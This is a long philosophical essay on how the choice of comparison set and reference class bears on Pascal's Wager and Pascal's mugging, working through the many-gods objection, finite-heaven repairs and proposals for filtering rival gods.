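# Which God, Which Mugger: The Choice of Comparison Set in Arguments from Tiny Probabilities and Huge Payoffs

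## How a tiny chance of a huge payoff comes to govern a decision

Pascal's Wager is an argument for religious commitment based on what a person stands to win or lose rather than on evidence that God exists. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in *Pensées* that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should still live as a believer, because believing risks a finite loss for the chance of an infinite gain. In Pascal's mugging, a modern relative of the Wager, an unarmed stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an enormous but finite return. Few people would hand over the wallet, yet the stranger's reasoning uses the same rule that people can use to decide whether to buy car insurance. Philosophers still disagree about whether the stranger's reasoning goes wrong and, if so, where.

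The rule is to maximize expected utility, where utility is a number for how much somebody values an outcome. You find an act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a bet on a coin in which you receive $10 if it lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. If you care only about the money, and each dollar matters to you as much as the last, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so you should take the bet. A large payoff can therefore make up for a small probability. On the same assumptions, a one-in-ten chance of $100 is worth exactly as much as a certain $10, and so is a one-in-a-billion chance of $10 billion.

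### The Wager

Ian Hacking, a historian of probability, called the Wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". The usual modern statement, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, has two possible acts and two possible states of the world:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
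| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The letters *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ stand for finite numbers, such as the value of a life with or without worldly pleasures. Wagering for God has an expected utility of (∞ × *p*) + *f*₁(1 − *p*), which is infinite as long as *p* is above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of *f*₂*p* + *f*₃(1 − *p*), which is finite. So anyone who maximizes expected utility and gives God's existence any positive probability should wager for God. If someone objects that he cannot simply decide to believe, Pascal recommends acting like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

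Pascal at first treats the question as an even bet because, he says, "Reason can decide nothing here". Many readers would not put the chance of God's existence at one half, but their disagreement doesn't affect the argument, since half of an infinite reward and a trillionth of it are both infinite.

An infinite reward creates problems for the Wager. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as outright commitment, and so does a plan to commit only if you win a lottery with a million tickets. The premises therefore do not single out wagering for God as the best act. Standard versions of decision theory also exclude infinite utilities. Hájek and Jackson describe a repair that makes the reward finite, so that ordinary arithmetic applies. The Wager addresses a finite number of people, so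 there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives God. A finite reward large enough to persuade the person with that probability will also persuade everyone who gives God a higher one.

### The mugging

The best-known finite version is *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009). Bostrom credits the name to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2007 version has a threat in place of the promise. In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a character called Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double its contents the next day, then ten times. Pascal refuses. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, and Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that his 1 in 1,000 applied to the earlier promise of 100 livres, and that he thinks the man is much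 less likely to deliver 20,000 livres, which he probably does not have.

So the mugger stops offering money. He claims magical powers and offers days of happy life. Pascal values such days without any ceiling, and 2,000 of them are worth twice as much to him as 1,000. He puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (a quadrillion is 10¹⁵, a 1 with fifteen zeros). He puts the probability that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and the sum runs:

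(1 / 10¹⁶) × 10¹⁸ = 100 expected days, at a cost of 1 day.

Pascal admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The suspicious step comes just before the calculation, when Pascal names a single probability for every promise the mugger might make, before hearing the promise. He had refused to do this when the mugger was offering livres. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay that discusses the philosopher Peter Baumann's objection to this step, examines how fast the probability should fall as the promise grows. If the probability falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can always win by promising more. If it falls at the same rate, every offer has the same expected return, so he gains nothing by promising more. If it falls faster, larger promises are worse bets than small ones.

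The essay argues for the same rate because a mugger could otherwise split a demand for $20 into 2,000 demands for a penny, with smaller promises to match, and get a different answer for the same total. This is more a reason to want consistency than evidence about muggers, and the essay concedes that it is strange to expect the same return from every deal.

The problem can also arise without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Suppose one donation will certainly save 1,000 lives and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion. The second has an expected value of 100,000 lives. Many people find fanaticism absurd when they picture a mugger in an alley, but much less absurd when they picture a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

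### Rival claims and similar cases

People who hear either argument tend to ask "Why this god?" or "Why this mugger?", objecting that it picks out one hypothesis from many. The objection can mean two things, and each has a different reply.

One objection to these arguments is that they leave out possibilities. Pascal's table includes only one God, but a different god might reward different conduct. Bostrom's characters discuss only whether the mugger will keep his promise, but Hájek and Jackson point out that any random person in a stadium might, for all you know, have the mugger's powers and be ready to reward you for handing over your wallet. The mugger might also repay your generosity with many days of misery. Hájek and Jackson find it hard to see how the calculation would come out with all these possibilities included. The comparison set is the group of rival hypotheses weighed against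 the claim on offer, and neither Pascal's argument nor the mugger's includes a rule for choosing it.

The objection can also be about the probability. Even people who accept the table as it stands can disagree about how likely the man is to pay. The natural way to estimate this is to look at how often people have paid in similar cases, which form the reference class. But the man fits several reference classes: strangers who want money in an alley, men who promise more than they could own, and men who claim to have magical powers. When Pascal declined to use the same 1 in 1,000 probability for 20,000 livres as for 100, he was in effect moving the mugger from a broad class to a narrower one.

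Someone can get one of these choices right and the other wrong. They might have an excellent estimate for this mugger but forget everyone else in the city, or list every conceivable rival but have no idea how probable any of them is.

The two choices are connected at one point, the partition, which is the division of the possibilities into hypotheses that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A person with no evidence can go wrong by giving every hypothesis the same probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery ticket: you either win or you don't, so by this method your chance of winning is one half. Applied to the Wager, the method gives God a probability of one half when the list is "God" and "no God". If ten different gods replace "God" on the list, each gets one eleventh, and the probability that some god exists rises to ten elevenths without any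 new evidence.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn discussed the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it a standard treatment in 1949. Every person belongs to many groups, and an event may be common in one group and rare in another. Even if the frequencies for all these groups are accurate, they don't determine which one to use for a particular person.

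*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid to get in. Ten of those present are former boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he is judged as a member of the crowd, 10 percent if he is judged as a former scout, and about 33 percent if he is judged as a Canadian.

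(The head counts contain a slip. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person belongs to both groups, and only Alfred does. With just 10 payers in all, Alfred must have paid. A dozen payers would repair the story and leave the percentages almost as they are.)

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which you have reliable statistics. For Alfred, the narrowest group is Canadian former scouts, but he is its only member. The next narrowest are former scouts and Canadians. Neither group contains the other, so the advice gives no reason to prefer one. Life insurers face the same problem. An insurer that compares a customer only with people identical to her has no one to compare her with, and each way of relaxing that requirement can produce a different death rate.

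The frequency theory defines a probability as how often something happens in a group, so it requires a choice of group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other accounts of probability face the same problem. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can give a figure for Alfred without counting anybody. But if the figure is to be more than a feeling, some of the evidence about Alfred has to shape it, and then they again have to choose between scouts and Canadians. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling the probability of a single case a degree of belief does not help until we know which objective considerations ought to constrain that belief.

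Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic, at least about predictions made for many people. Suppose two hospital models predict which patients will need to come back, and they disagree about a large number of them. The hospital can group those patients together and count how many return. At least one of the models will turn out to be wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. Two equally well-supported models therefore cannot go on disagreeing widely about a large share of the patients. The method depends on having many cases with known outcomes, and Roth and Tolbert accept that it does not solve the problem for a single individual. Pascal faces one mugger and has no known outcomes to count, so the method does not help him.

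### What the size of the payoff does to a mistake

The reference class problem usually does little harm when the stakes are ordinary. Suppose somebody offers you the earlier bet, but on Alfred instead of the coin. You win $10 if he failed to pay and lose $1 if he paid. Your expected gain is $9.89 if you class him with the crowd, about $2.67 if you class him with the Canadians and 10 cents if you class him with the scouts. These estimates differ widely, but all of them favour the bet. If the stake were slightly larger, classing him with the scouts would make the bet unfavourable, but you would still lose a couple of dollars at most. You could also take many such bets and keep a record to find out which groups had given you bad estimates.

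An error in a probability changes the expected utility by the error times the payoff. For Alfred, an error of one percentage point shifts the expected gain by 11 cents. For the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days, an error of one in 10 quadrillion shifts it by 100 days, a hundred times the value of everything in the wallet. Pascal breaks even at a probability of one in 10¹⁸, so at his own estimate of one in 10¹⁶ he should pay. If he had considered a different group of people and estimated one in 10¹⁹, the offer would have been worth a tenth of a day and he should have kept his money. No record of kept and broken promises could distinguish these estimates, because it would need quadrillions of entries before the difference began to show, so the decision depends on a part of the number that Pascal more or less made up.

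Pascal cannot appeal to a long run of similar bets either. One common reason for maximizing expected utility is that, over many bets, the average result tends towards the expected one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* object that the Wager cannot be repeated, and that expected utility is a poor guide to a single choice when the possible results differ enormously. The same holds in the alley. Pascal gets 1,000 quadrillion extra days or, almost certainly, loses his wallet, and no outcome gives him 100 extra days.

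When the reward is infinite, small errors in the probability no longer matter. Wagering for God has infinite expected utility whether the probability that God exists is one in ten or one in a trillion, so within Pascal's two-column table, a dispute about reference classes matters only if it could bring that probability down to zero. Which gods the table includes matters far more. If a second god offers an infinite reward for some other way of life, that life also has infinite expected utility, and comparing expected utilities, which settled the choice between belief and unbelief, can't settle the choice between the two gods.

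## Which god: the Wager when several gods are on the list

In the eighteenth century the French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the Wager by remarking that "[a]n Imam could reason just as well this way". His remark is an early form of the many-gods objection, which is that other possible gods reward other conduct, so Pascal's reasoning does not single out Christianity and may not favour religion at all. The objection's strength depends on which gods the decision table includes. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018), the philosopher Craig Duncan adds them one at a time.

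In the simplest case, there are two gods. One saves only Christians, the other saves only Muslims, and each annihilates everybody else at death, so the loss from a wrong bet is finite. Both ways of life then have infinite expected utility, and Diderot's imam has as good an argument as Pascal. Non-belief still has only finite expected utility, so anyone who maximizes expected utility has to pick a religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of the Wager along these lines by the philosopher Jeff Jordan. Someone who cannot choose between the religions is like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay, and would do better to choose either one.

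Only some additional gods weaken Pascal's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rival god has to offer an infinite reward, since otherwise Pascal's God is still the better bet. This seems to rule out Kali and Odin. The rivals also have to demand incompatible things. For example, God may have a favourite real number, but if he also saves people who guess it wrong, the choice of number doesn't affect the wager.

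### A god who prefers skeptics

The non-believer could next add an inclusive god, who saves Christians, Muslims and non-believers alike, so that non-belief has infinite expected utility too. Duncan thinks a defender of the Wager has a good reply: non-belief is still the riskier bet. Suppose each exclusive god has a probability of 5 percent and the inclusive god 2 percent. A Christian reaches heaven if either the Christian-favoring god or the inclusive god exists, a 7 percent chance, while the non-believer has only a 2 percent chance. The reply is sensible, but Pascal's calculation doesn't support it, because a 7 percent chance and a 2 percent chance of an infinite reward both have infinite expected utility.

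A better move for the non-believer is to add a skeptic-favoring god, who saves people without religious belief and annihilates the rest.

| | Christian-favoring god | Muslim-favoring god | Skeptic-favoring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Non-belief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Every row now contains one infinite reward, so every option has infinite expected utility. The non-believer only has to admit that the skeptic-favoring god has some chance of existing, which is all the Wager assumes about Pascal's God. Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the many-gods objection, because it would defeat the Wager however small that chance was, as long as it was above zero.

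The idea is old. David Hume wrote in his *Dialogues* that if God took offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence. Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, imagines a harsher figure called the Perverse Master, who gives infinite torment to anyone who believes in any supernatural being, including the Master himself, and infinite bliss to anyone who believes in none. Martin uses a version of the Wager in which God sends unbelievers to an infinite hell. He argues that for every god with infinite rewards and punishments, someone can think of another whose rewards and punishments cancel them, leaving only the finite values. Martin thinks that if no supernatural being exists, people are better off without belief, partly because they then have to face their own problems, so he concludes that the Wager becomes an argument for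 atheism.

The weak step is cancelling the infinite payoffs, because infinity minus infinity is undefined, as Graham Oppy notes in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018). With both God and the Perverse Master in the table, the expected utilities of belief in God and non-belief are undefined, so neither can be the better choice. Enormous finite rewards and punishments of the same size would cancel only if the two beings were exactly equally probable.

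Oppy's earlier paper, *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, gives a longer list of gods. One has settled everyone's fate in advance, so you may as well enjoy this life. Another looks kindly on agnostics and atheists because they proportion their belief to the evidence. The list also includes a committee of gods who disagree about the entry requirements for heaven and take turns deciding. Oppy then shows that the list can be extended without end, because for every number *n* there could be a god who rewards only people who live for exactly *n* years, and another who rewards only the first *n* people to die.

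Oppy uses these silly gods to make a serious point about Pascal's audience, who think that reason cannot decide whether God exists. Someone that skeptical about reason can hardly claim to know that Pascal's God is more probable than a god who rewards people for dying at 83. If infinitely many gods deserve equal treatment, each can have at most an infinitesimal probability, meaning one smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. An infinite reward multiplied by an infinitesimal probability need not give an infinite expected value. Some defenders of the Wager reply that invented gods do not belong on the list, but it is hard to justify excluding them while holding that reason can decide nothing here.

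### Two lottery tickets

Duncan rejects the ambitious objection, even though he thinks that the Wager fails. His reason is an example with two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, of which one is white and the rest are black. A ticket called SAFE BET pays a million dollars if someone draws a black marble, and a ticket called LONG SHOT pays a million dollars if someone draws the white one. Anybody offered a free choice would take SAFE BET. If the prize is a trillion units of happiness, the choice is even clearer. Now make the prize infinite:

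SAFE BET: 0.999999 × ∞ = ∞

LONG SHOT: 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

Because the prize is now infinite, the two tickets have the same expected utility, even if one is more likely to win. The same was true of the coin toss and outright commitment to God. Maximizing expected utility therefore gives you no reason to prefer either ticket.

It would be absurd to call the tickets equally good. Hájek and Jackson add that probability ought to matter more with an infinite prize than with a finite one, since more is at stake. But if SAFE BET is better, decision theory needs a way to rank it higher, and that method will also apply to gods. A non-believer who relies on a barely possible god who favors skeptics may then be in the same position as someone holding LONG SHOT.

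As a repair, George Schlesinger and Jordan both propose adding a rule that when several options have infinite expected utility, you should choose the one most likely to yield the infinite good. This gives the right answer about the tickets. It also rules out tossing a coin over whether to wager for God, since committing outright gives you a better chance of reaching heaven. The philosopher Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc. It produces the answer people want but lacks the support that philosophers have built for maximizing expected utility.

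Paul Bartha has tried to supply that support by measuring every outcome relative to the best one. In Oppy's account of the method, salvation counts as 1 and everything finite counts as 0, so the value of a wager is the probability that it leads to salvation. Without any extra rule, SAFE BET scores 0.999999 and LONG SHOT scores 0.000001.

Bartha goes further and argues that the many-gods objection adds no new threat to the Wager. He asks people to adjust the probability of each god according to how well a bet on that god does, until the probabilities settle. Suppose a jealous god who saves only his own worshippers and a very nice god who saves everyone start out equally probable. A bet on the jealous god succeeds whichever of them exists, while a bet on the nice god succeeds only if the nice god exists. The jealous god's probability rises from one half to two thirds after one adjustment, to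 six sevenths after another, and then on towards 1, although no evidence about either god has come in. Oppy objects that a jealous cartel of gods would be as good a bet as a single jealous god. The method also fails to rule out the skeptic-favoring god. If he and a jealous god are the only possibilities, and they start at 49 and 51 percent, the adjustments drive whichever god starts ahead towards certainty, so the result depends on the small difference in the starting probabilities.

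### Putting a finite number on heaven

Duncan prefers to drop the infinite reward. He thinks the idea behind the Wager is that salvation is so good that nothing in this life matters beside any real chance of it, and that a large enough finite number expresses this just as well. He calls the number *H*, for heaven, and describes it as "arbitrarily large", meaning that you can make it as big as you need to outweigh worldly things. If the probability of heaven is so small that its expected value falls to ordinary size, you choose a bigger *H*. With heaven as the prize, SAFE BET is then worth nearly a million times as much as LONG SHOT. Some of the Wager's defenders, including Jordan (1998) in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, recommend the same change.

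Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, had already considered a finite heaven and objected to it on Pascal's behalf. Pascal thought of salvation as the best possible thing ("If you gain, you gain all"). An infinite reward fits that description because adding one to infinity leaves it unchanged. If heaven's value were finite, God could have made a better one, and it is hard to see why a perfect being would stop where he did. Duncan also sees a danger that rival sects could fall into an endless bidding war, each claiming that its god offers a greater reward than the others.

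Duncan answers both worries by saying that *H* represents the incomparable goodness of salvation and does not measure it, so a sect that announces a bigger number has misunderstood what the number is for. That seems right about God's supposed stinginess, but it stops sects from outbidding one another only because Duncan assigns the same *H* to every heaven. If you had some reason to think that one heaven was a thousand times better than another, the god who offered it could be a thousand times less probable and still be as good a bet. Duncan's answer therefore needs the assumption that all heavens are equally good, which he simply stipulates. That assumption is fairly natural for salvation, but much less natural for a mugger who names his own figure.

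A limit on how much happiness a person can enjoy would also end the bidding among gods, since none could usefully offer more. Hájek considers such a limit and asks why God would have created people with that one rather than a higher one.

### Why a small difference decides

With *H* in the table, write *c*, *m*, *s* and *n* for the probabilities of the Christian-favoring god, the Muslim-favoring god, the skeptic-favoring god and no god. Christianity has an expected utility of *cH* + *A*, where *A* is the sum of the finite entries in its row, each multiplied by its probability. Non-belief has an expected utility of *sH* + *B*, where *B* is the same sum for its own row. Christianity is the better bet when

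*cH* + *A* > *sH* + *B*

Moving the terms with *H* to one side gives

*H*(*c* − *s*) > *B* − *A*

and dividing by *H* gives

*c* − *s* > (*B* − *A*) / *H*

*B* − *A* is the advantage of non-belief in finite goods, such as free Sundays and the pleasures a believer gives up. Since this advantage is fixed and *H* can be as large as you like, the right-hand side can be as close to zero as you like. For practical purposes, belief is better than non-belief if *c* is greater than *s*, and worse if *c* is smaller.

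Suppose non-belief has an advantage of 100 units in finite goods and *H* is 10³⁰. Duncan illustrates with probabilities of 0.00002 for the Christian-favoring god and 0.00001 for the skeptic-favoring god. That difference of 0.00001 puts belief ahead by about 10²⁵ units. If the two probabilities were swapped, non-belief would be ahead by about the same amount. The 100 units could affect the choice only if the probabilities differed by less than about 10⁻²⁸.

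We can compare Islam with non-belief, or Christianity with Islam, in the same way. An inclusive god would add the same multiple of *H* to every row, so he doesn't affect the comparison. The ambitious objection fails because a tiny probability of a skeptic-favoring god does not justify non-belief if the Christian-favoring god is slightly more probable. Schlesinger and Jordan's rule gives the same result without assuming that heaven has finite value, since it also favors whichever god is more probable.

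In *Pascal's Wager is a possible bet (but not a very good one)*, Oppy says that atheists and agnostics typically see no more reason, or "hardly any more", to believe in the Christian God than in countless other deities. With *H* in the table, an atheist who admits to even "hardly any more" reason has lost the argument.

### Scripture against fairness

Duncan calls his own version of the many-gods objection modest. He argues only that nobody who thinks responsibly about the evidence is in a position to say which of *s* and *c* is greater, rather than trying to prove that *s* is. This defence seems weak at first, because only one of the two gods has any scriptural testimony, that of the New Testament.

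Duncan considers the testimony very weak. The Gospels contradict one another in places, and their writers were not eyewitnesses and worked decades after the events. The church accepted some texts and rejected others, and other religions have scriptures and miracles of their own. He does not try to prove all this, and asks readers who disagree to grant it for the sake of argument. But even very weak evidence would put *c* ahead, so the non-believer needs something to offset it.

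He looks for it in the unfairness of both gods. Each withholds an incomparable good from people because of beliefs they hold innocently, and a morally perfect being would not do that. Philip Quinn, a philosopher of religion, had argued that nobody can complain about this, because no finite creature deserves an infinite reward and salvation is always a gift. Duncan replies with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except the one with red hair. The teacher has done something wrong, even though none of the children deserved candy.

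If the argument were certain, both gods would be impossible and the Wager would fail without any comparison between them. But Duncan does not claim that it is certain, so he gives both gods a probability above zero, though "a small fraction of 1% at most". People can be unsure whether something is impossible. For example, mathematicians do not know whether a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is impossible.

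So far this counts equally against both gods. Duncan separates them by noting that the Wager addresses people who lack sufficient evidence for God. In that situation, the non-believer respects the evidence and the believer goes beyond it. A god who gave people too little evidence would be unfair to reward them for respecting the lack of it, and more unfair to reward them for believing anyway. Fairness therefore gives a slight advantage to the skeptic-favoring god, while scripture gives one to the Christian-favoring god. Duncan doubts that people can weigh these advantages precisely enough to find a difference of, say, 0.001 percent.

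The small probabilities support this argument less than he suggests, because it can be easy to tell which of two tiny chances is larger. In a lottery with ten million tickets, someone with two tickets clearly has a better chance than someone with one. A ceiling on both probabilities limits how far *c* can exceed *s*, but the believer only needs *c* to exceed *s* at all. If scripture makes the Christian-favoring god ten times as probable and fairness makes the skeptic-favoring god twice as probable, the believer wins, however low the ceiling is. The modest objection therefore works only if there is no good way to tell whether scripture or fairness is the stronger consideration.

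A believer can point out that for many centuries some of the cleverest people in Europe thought that God saves only Christians, and did not find this obviously unjust. Duncan answers that these theologians believed God had given sufficient proof of Christianity, so that people who rejected it were at fault. The Christian apologist William Lane Craig takes this view today, and claims that a person fails to become a Christian because "he loves darkness rather than light". But nobody can combine this view with the Wager, which assumes that the evidence is insufficient.

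Believers can also try basing the Wager on a different god. A god who saves every theist would be less arbitrary than one who saves only Christians. But Duncan points out that scriptures usually describe a god who favours the people who accept those very scriptures, so they give this god much less support. A morally flawed god who favours Christians escapes the objection about fairness, but he also lacks scriptural support because the Bible does not describe him. A third suggestion is that God saves people who ask his forgiveness, which requires belief but does not reward belief as such. Duncan thinks that a good god would care about remorse, and that a wrongdoer should ask forgiveness from the people he has wronged.

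The reply about insufficient evidence is the strongest part of the case, but it does not work against everyone, because evidence too weak to justify belief can still be substantial. Someone who gives Christianity a probability of 20 percent does not have enough evidence to believe it, but she may find even its exclusive form far more probable than a god philosophers invented to answer Pascal. Unless Duncan's moral argument changes her mind, the Wager still gives her a reason to believe. The modest objection works best against the Wager in its best-known form, where any probability above zero is supposed to be enough.

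For a person who does share Duncan's low opinion of the evidence, the result is a stalemate. Free Sundays cannot break it, because even an undetectably small difference between *c* and *s*, multiplied by *H*, would outweigh them. She therefore cannot use Martin's argument for atheism. It is not imprudent for her to reject the Wager, or for a believer with other reasons for his faith to keep it.

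## Which religions may be left off the list

The god who rewards skeptics is one of many that philosophers have invented to challenge Pascal's Wager. Another rewards people who step on every third crack in the sidewalk, and another saves only those who prefer Chardonnay to every other wine. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response* (2012), Lawrence Pasternack adds a god who requires purple slippers indoors. Defenders of the Wager would like a rule that excludes such gods but keeps Pascal's. Non-believers must be able to accept the rule, because the Wager is meant for them. The rule must also be compatible with the argument's main attraction, which is that it works with any probability above zero.

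### Only religions with a tradition

Jordan would keep only hypotheses that "enjoy the backing of a living tradition". As Pasternack explains the proposal, many generations have examined the traditional religions and were as well placed to judge them as we are. Nobody has examined the purple-slipper god in this way. Jordan calls such gods "maximally implausible" and drops them, much as someone betting on a coin ignores the chance that it will land on its edge.

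Pasternack replies that earlier generations were as clever as we are but knew less. Thomas Aquinas may have been Newton's equal as a thinker, but he lived before Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo, and Newton's law of inertia undercuts Aquinas's argument that motion requires a first mover. People also believed for centuries that demons spread disease. Pasternack adds that Jordan's rule would condemn the first believers of every religion, who had no tradition behind them. Saka (2001) makes the same point in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*.

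Jordan could answer that centuries of scrutiny still matter. That seems fair, but it is only a reason to give the purple-slipper god a lower probability than Pascal's God, and Jordan needs a reason to leave him out altogether.

The rule also leaves too many options on the list. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Saka describes an atheistic form of Buddhism in which people attain nirvana by clearing their minds, and believing in God gets in the way. Buddhism is older than Christianity, so an appeal to tradition can't exclude it. This form of Buddhism also blocks Jordan's "ecumenical" fallback, which treats all the theistic religions as a single option and recommends that option over atheism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an infinite reward could even come from something other than a god, such as a machine that gives everybody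 endless pleasure, whatever they believe.

Some defenders speak of "genuine options" instead of traditions, but Saka complains that they never define the phrase. If it means options that don't strike you as bizarre, he finds it hard to distinguish the test from prejudice. Jordan is more definite. He calls a hypothesis live if you could adopt it without revising a great many of your other beliefs. Theism is live in this sense for many people today, but Druidism is not. When two options have about equal practical support, he recommends the one that requires less revision.

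As a tie-breaker this is reasonable, but it may not break the tie in Pascal's favor. Jordan thinks a god who rewards atheists would be a live hypothesis for few people. But an atheist doesn't have to believe in that god to benefit from him. She only has to carry on as she is, which requires no revision.

James Franklin, a historian of probability, limits the list to what Pascal's own readers found plausible. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that worldly Parisians in 1660 gave real probability to "just Catholicism and atheism". Saka answers that they knew about Judaism, Islam, Greco-Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more. Both could be right, since Franklin is talking about what they took seriously and Saka about what they had heard of. But then the Wager works for people who had already dismissed Islam,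 without justifying that dismissal.

### The simplest god

William Lycan and Schlesinger borrow a principle from science. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. They argue that an "absolutely perfect" god is simple because that phrase implies all the other attributes that believers traditionally ascribe to God. Someone who proposes a rival, such as the purple-slipper god, still has to say how powerful the god is and why it cares about slippers, and every extra detail makes it less probable.

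This has some force against slippers but much less against the skeptic-favoring god, because the Wager depends on what a god rewards, and the phrase "absolutely perfect" leaves that open. To get Pascal's table, you have to add that a perfect being saves believers and nobody else, while the rival table needs a perfect being who saves people who follow the evidence. Neither addition is obviously simpler, and Duncan's argument about fairness suggests that the second fits perfection slightly better.

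Schlesinger also appeals to the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which holds that everything has an explanation. Saka replies that anyone who accepts a form of the principle strong enough to support God is probably already a theist, so doesn't need the Wager. He thinks arguments from simplicity and testimony face similar problems.

### Gods too improbable to count

Craig says the probability that Odin or Zeus is the true god is "so utterly negligible" that we can safely ignore them. He also suggests using evidence to cut the list to two, three or four options, and then wagering among those. He thinks Pascal saw the choice as between Christianity and naturalism, the view that nature is all there is.

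But if a believer may ignore Odin at one in a million, a non-believer who puts Christianity at one in ten million may ignore that too. Craig would say that the evidence for Christianity is far better than this, and he may be right, but then the argument depends on that evidence. A Wager with a threshold gives no reason to believe to people who put Christianity below it, and "any probability above zero" was meant to persuade those people.

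The philosopher Amanda Askell (2012) defends the Wager in *Common objections to Pascal's wager* and rejects this shortcut. She says that someone who thinks the probability of God's existence is nearly zero can avoid the Wager's conclusion only by treating low probabilities as zero even when the stakes are extreme, which "seems like a bad principle". Sorensen likewise thinks that when the stakes are high enough, it is irrational to dismiss a possibility you have admitted.

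Jordan is willing to assign some possibilities a probability of exactly zero. It is logically possible that a woman called Jones had no parents, but Jones may reasonably give that zero probability. Jordan would treat a cooked-up theology with no evidence behind it in the same way. He admits that this exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss, though he thinks only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it. A more serious problem is that atheists can use zeros too. An atheist who thinks that the idea of God is incoherent, or that nothing supports it beyond bare possibility, can give Pascal's God zero probability on the same grounds, and wagering then has only finite value for her.

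Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, defend a short list on practical grounds. Every decision table leaves out infinitely many ways the world could be, and nobody could decide anything if all of them had to be included. Jackson and Rogers see no reason to treat religion differently, but the size of the stakes is a reason. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, so little is at stake that you can usually ignore remote possibilities without changing the answer, whereas a remote possibility of an infinite reward could change it.

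Small probabilities can also add up. Suppose you give a 2 percent probability to a god who favors Christians, and a 0.01 percent probability to each of 300 obscure gods who all reward vegetarians. Each obscure god looks negligible, but together they give vegetarians a 3 percent chance of heaven, compared with 2 percent for Christians who eat meat. Dropping the obscure gods one at a time therefore gives the wrong answer. It would be safe only if you knew that they didn't favor the same conduct.

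A defender of the wager can give up the claim that it works for any probability above zero. Rota (2016), in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, argues that committing to a Christian life is rational for someone who reasonably gives Christianity a probability of at least one half. The alternatives then have to share the remaining probability, so no rival god can be more probable, no matter how many gods philosophers invent. This deals with the long list better than any of the filters does, but it applies only to people who already think Christianity at least as likely as not.

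### Following the most probable god

Askell would rather leave every god on the list and follow whichever gives the best chance of heaven, as Schlesinger and Jordan's rule also recommends. Her argument is a version of SAFE BET and LONG SHOT in which St Peter offers two doors instead of two tickets. A long list then does no harm, as long as the extra gods are improbable and not too many of them reward the same choice.

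Askell treats the god who favors skeptics as an ordinary candidate. The evidence for this god is that God seems to be hidden and has made people capable of following evidence. But God has also made people capable of calculating expected utilities, and a great deal of historical testimony supports gods who love belief. Askell suspects that the case against the skeptic-favoring god is stronger. She also says that a critic who raises this possibility has already accepted the Wager and is "just quibbling about what God wants us to do".

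Askell asks a critic who thinks God is exactly as likely to reward belief as non-belief what evidence could support such a "perfect symmetry". If the probabilities were tied, you could flip a coin. This is a good reply to someone who claims the probabilities are equal, but Duncan claims only that nobody can tell which is greater. You can be unable to rank two probabilities without thinking they are the same.

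Jackson and Rogers also consider how good each heaven is and how bad each hell is. They assume that nobody can enjoy infinite happiness in a single moment, so a heaven is infinite only because it never ends. They add up the expected happiness and suffering over longer and longer periods and compare the totals by their ratio. In their example, Peter is choosing among eight worldviews, of which atheism, at 50 percent, is the most probable. Atheism is his best choice over 100 years, but Buddhism is best over 100 trillion years, because he gives it a 10 percent probability and takes its afterlife to be very long, though finite. As the period grows without limit, only the worldviews with endless afterlives still matter.

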